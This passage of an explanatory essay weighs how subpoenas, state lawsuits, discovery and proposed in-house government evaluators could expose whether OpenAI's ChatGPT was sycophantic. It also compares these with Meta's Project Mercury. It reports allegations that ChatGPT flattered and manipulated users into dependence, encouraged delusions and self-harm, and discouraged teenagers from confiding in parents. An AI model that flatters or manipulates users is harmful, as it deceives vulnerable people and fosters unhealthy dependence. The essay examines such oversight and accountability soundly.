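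For someone judging the analyst's credibility, the study's most serious limit is that it includes only successful cases. It has no false or mistaken claims for comparison, so it cannot show whether people with moral motives are right more often than people with grudges.

### The subpoena from 42 states

Investigators can sometimes get a company's records without an insider volunteering them. A subpoena is a legal order to produce documents or testify, and state attorneys general can issue one under consumer protection law before they sue. On 12 June 2026, New York's attorney general served one on OpenAI on behalf of a coalition of 42 attorneys general. Bernama's *OpenAI Being Investigated By Coalition Of 42 Us State Attorneys General* (2026) takes that figure from the *Wall Street Journal*. New York and Colorado helped lead the investigation, according to ABA Journal's *State attorneys general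 open investigation into OpenAI, company says*.

The *Journal*, which had seen the subpoena, said that the states wanted documents on "user engagement and retention" and "model sycophancy", as well as advertising, consumer and health data, minors and seniors, deep learning models, and company policies (Goddard, 2026, *OpenAI Investigated by State Attorneys General*). Reuters' *OpenAI under investigation by group of state attorneys general, source says* (2026) gave nearly the same list from an unnamed person, but left out sycophancy. That was the most important item for anyone interested in manipulation, which is a good reason to prefer a document to somebody's summary of it.

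With records on both sycophancy and retention, the states could compare each ChatGPT version's sycophancy results with its return rate and see whether the two rose together, which no outsider has been able to do. They could also learn whether managers had made the same comparison.

The request is not evidence of what the records contain. Tech Times' *ChatGPT Faces 42-State Probe* (2026) described sycophancy in its headline as a "design flaw" named in the subpoena, but a request for documents about sycophancy is not a finding that the design is flawed. Tech Times reports that the subpoena came four days after OpenAI had filed confidentially to sell shares to the public, so the company had an unusually strong reason to avoid looking obstructive. According to PBS's *OpenAI hit with multistate probe into possible user harm* (2026), OpenAI said that it took the states' concerns seriously, would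 respond "constructively", and already had measures to protect its users.

A subpoena's usefulness depends on how well it defines its terms. When the Alabama Attorney General (2026) ordered OpenAI to produce records about the July 2026 hacking incident, the state's lawyers first defined "OpenAI" as six named companies, together with their employees, officers, agents, board members and affiliates. They then defined the incident, which is fairly easy to do for an attack in a known month. Flattery is much harder to define, because employees may have discussed it without using the word "sycophancy". A search for that word would miss an employee's message that a new version "felt off", or a table of results labelled only "HH".

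An insider who knew the code name, the Slack channel and the title of the classifier could supply the missing search terms. She could also recognise an incomplete answer like the one California says it got about the hacking incident.

### What eight states allege

On 14 October 2026, the attorneys general of Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia sued OpenAI, each in their own state's courts. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) found long identical passages in the complaints and reports that the states share lawyers. The complaints' agreement is therefore weaker evidence than agreement among eight independent investigations would be. All but one of the attorneys general are Republicans (*Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens*), whereas the coalition behind the June subpoena was bipartisan.

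The states mainly allege that OpenAI called ChatGPT safe when it was harmful. They say it encouraged suicide, violence and delusions, and gave dangerous medical advice and bad tax advice. They also allege that OpenAI used sycophancy and the imitation of human emotion to manipulate users, keep them engaged and make them dependent. In a second group of claims, they allege that OpenAI collected children's data without proper consent.

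The public evidence about HH does not establish the manipulation claim. OpenAI has admitted that it released HH partly because users liked it, but misjudging a popular update is different from planning to make people dependent. The states may not have to prove such a plan, because a case about false assurances depends mostly on what OpenAI told the public and whether it was true. Internal test results would be useful evidence of whether it was true.

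Some of the allegations would be easy to check with the right records. Arizona says that ChatGPT encourages teenagers to share personal information and at times discourages them from telling parents, friends or the authorities. OpenAI could search a sample of teenagers' conversations for such advice and count how often it appeared. Someone would then have to read those conversations, since a teenager with a violent parent may have good reason to confide in another adult first. Other passages, such as Idaho's reference to "a plausible threat of civilizational collapse" (quoted in Fortune's *States sue OpenAI, saying it gives life to 'cyberhacking agents'*, 2026), are much harder to test.

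The states are seeking penalties, damages, and court orders that would change how ChatGPT works, according to Stanciuc (2026), *‘OpenAI is hurting kids’*. They also accuse OpenAI of creating a public nuisance by endangering residents' health.

OpenAI replied that it had built "industry-leading age-specific protections" and that no system can be perfect. It said it would add more safeguards with experts' help, and asked for industry-wide rules. Levy reports that it also cited its requirement that users under 18 have a parent's permission. OpenAI's best defence may be that, as Fortune notes, all of the incidents could date from before August 2026, when it introduced a version of ChatGPT for teenagers. The states answered that it was far from clear that the current version was any less dangerous, and the advocacy group Common Sense Media said that some of the new protections did not work as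 intended. Even if the protections do work, they would not show that OpenAI's earlier assurances were true, and they would do little for an adult whose delusion ChatGPT had encouraged.

Insiders helped the states before any court ordered OpenAI to hand over its files. According to Bernard and Hendrix, the states rely on several whistleblowers and internal watchdogs to argue that OpenAI should have known about the dangers. Florida, which sued in June, likewise accuses the company of "suppressing internal safety warnings" (Florida Attorney General, *Attorney General James Uthmeier Files First-in-the-Nation State-Led Lawsuit Against OpenAI*). Texas has also sued, alleging that ChatGPT often gives harmful advice and is addictive to children (Law360, *Texas Sues OpenAI, Altman Over ChatGPT Safety Claims*).

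If a judge allows a case to proceed, the two sides enter *discovery*, in which each can demand relevant documents from the other and question witnesses under oath. The states could then compare what former employees have said in public with the messages they were describing. OpenAI could do the same and produce messages its critics left out.

Companies sometimes resist disclosure by calling their records trade secrets. In *Private Accountability in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, which predates ChatGPT, Katyal (2019) argues that many algorithms escape scrutiny because companies own them, and that courts too often refuse to let defendants see the software behind the evidence against them. She proposes whistleblower protection as one remedy. Her example is Christopher Wylie, who risked liability for breaking his nondisclosure agreements when he revealed that the political consultancy Cambridge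 Analytica had harvested about 50 million Facebook profiles. Federal inquiries followed. In a civil case, a judge can often protect trade secrets by showing the records only to the other side's lawyers and experts, but the public then learns little unless the judge later unseals them.

### Project Mercury

The lawsuits against Meta show what discovery can find and how long it can take. In November 2025 a federal court unsealed a brief by lawyers for school districts suing Meta and other social media companies. Reuters described it in *Meta buried ‘causal’ evidence of social media harm, US court filings allege* (2025). According to the brief, Meta's researchers had worked with the survey company Nielsen on the study that Meta dropped in 2020, code-named Project Mercury, and people who stopped using Facebook for a week reported less depression, loneliness, anxiety and social comparison.

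This was a *deactivation study*, which tests a product's effect by having people stop using it. Such a study can give much stronger evidence of cause and effect than Instagram's surveys, which asked teenagers to judge the app's influence on themselves. The plaintiffs allege that Meta stopped the work because it disliked the results. They quote a researcher who wrote that the study did show a "causal impact on social comparison".

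Meta said that it ended the study because the method was flawed. According to the plaintiffs, staff had attributed the bad results to the "existing media narrative" about the company. This is a serious scientific objection. Researchers cannot give participants a placebo version of Facebook, so people in a deactivation study know that they have given it up. If they have read that Facebook makes people unhappy, they may expect to feel better and report that they do.

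But researchers could have tested the objection by asking people beforehand what effect they expected, then checking whether those who expected no benefit also improved. They could also have added measures that depend less on opinion, such as hours of sleep. A company that doubts a worrying result has a good reason to run a better study, and the brief alleges that Meta did not run one.

The brief argues one side's case with quotations that side chose, and the documents behind it were still sealed when Reuters reported on it. As with an insider's slides, a reader would want to know the number of participants, the size of each effect, and the rest of the researchers' discussion. Meta's lawyers do have those documents and can point out anything misleading, which would be hard to do with an unknown person's leak to a newspaper.

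Every participant in the trial by OpenAI and MIT used a chatbot, so the trial did not test the effect of going without one. A study could test this by having heavy users stop using ChatGPT for a month. If they felt less lonely afterward, the case that ChatGPT was harming them would be much stronger. An employee could say whether OpenAI has ever run or proposed such a study.

### Government evaluators inside the company

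Subpoenas and lawsuits mostly uncover what a company has already done. The SAFE AI Act, a proposal in Congress, would place government evaluators inside AI companies, much as the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission keeps resident inspectors at nuclear power plants. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) describes the act as a discussion draft with one Republican backer. The act would also make developers liable for unintended actions by their models against third parties, and most of its measures would take 18 months to start.

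A resident evaluator could see the analyst's result before the update reached the public and ask for a larger test the same day. Employees could also suggest where the evaluator should look without sending documents outside the company. This would be less conspicuous than writing to the attorney general, though in a small team a manager might still guess who had talked.

Whether the evaluators would notice flattery depends on what Congress asked them to examine. People hired to check whether a chatbot helps with weapons or hacking might never look at an A/B test of a friendlier tone. Even with full access, they would read only a small part of what a large company produces and would depend on staff to explain it. They might also become too friendly with those staff, as inspectors in other industries sometimes do with the people they inspect. The states' settlement with Meta gives an outside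 auditor access to staff and raw data, so there will soon be some evidence of how well this kind of access works.

### What each route can deliver

| Route | Speed | What it can reveal | Risk to the insider | Does an outsider need to know what to ask for? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| An insider's report | Days to months | What one person saw or copied | High | No |
| A subpoena | Months | Records that match the request | Lower, if nobody learns who helped | Yes |
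| Discovery in a lawsuit | Years | Many records, and testimony under oath | Lower for a witness whom the court orders to testify | Yes, but lawyers can ask again |
| Resident evaluators (proposed) | Possibly before release | Whatever the law lets them see | Probably lower | Less, because they can look around |

Speed matters more for chatbots than for most products because companies replace chatbots quickly. The public learned about Project Mercury some five years after the study, and the states' case against Meta took nearly three years to reach trial. OpenAI withdrew HH within days and retired GPT-4o, the model behind it, less than a year later. A court may therefore establish how a chatbot manipulated its users long after they have moved to another one. The finding could still bring compensation and deter other companies, but it would come too late to warn those users.

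An insider can act sooner than a court, but at far greater personal risk. An employee who testifies under a court order is in a much safer legal position than one who volunteers confidential records to a reporter. However, lawyers can seek an employee's testimony only if they know that she exists and that her work matters. If the analyst never tells anyone about her classifier, the states might question the launch manager for a day without hearing of it.

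Timing also matters because companies routinely delete old chats and test data. In the United States, a company must normally preserve relevant records once it can reasonably expect a lawsuit over them. A prompt report from the analyst, naming the test and the classifier, could lead an attorney general to tell the company to keep those files, which might be gone if the analyst waited two years.
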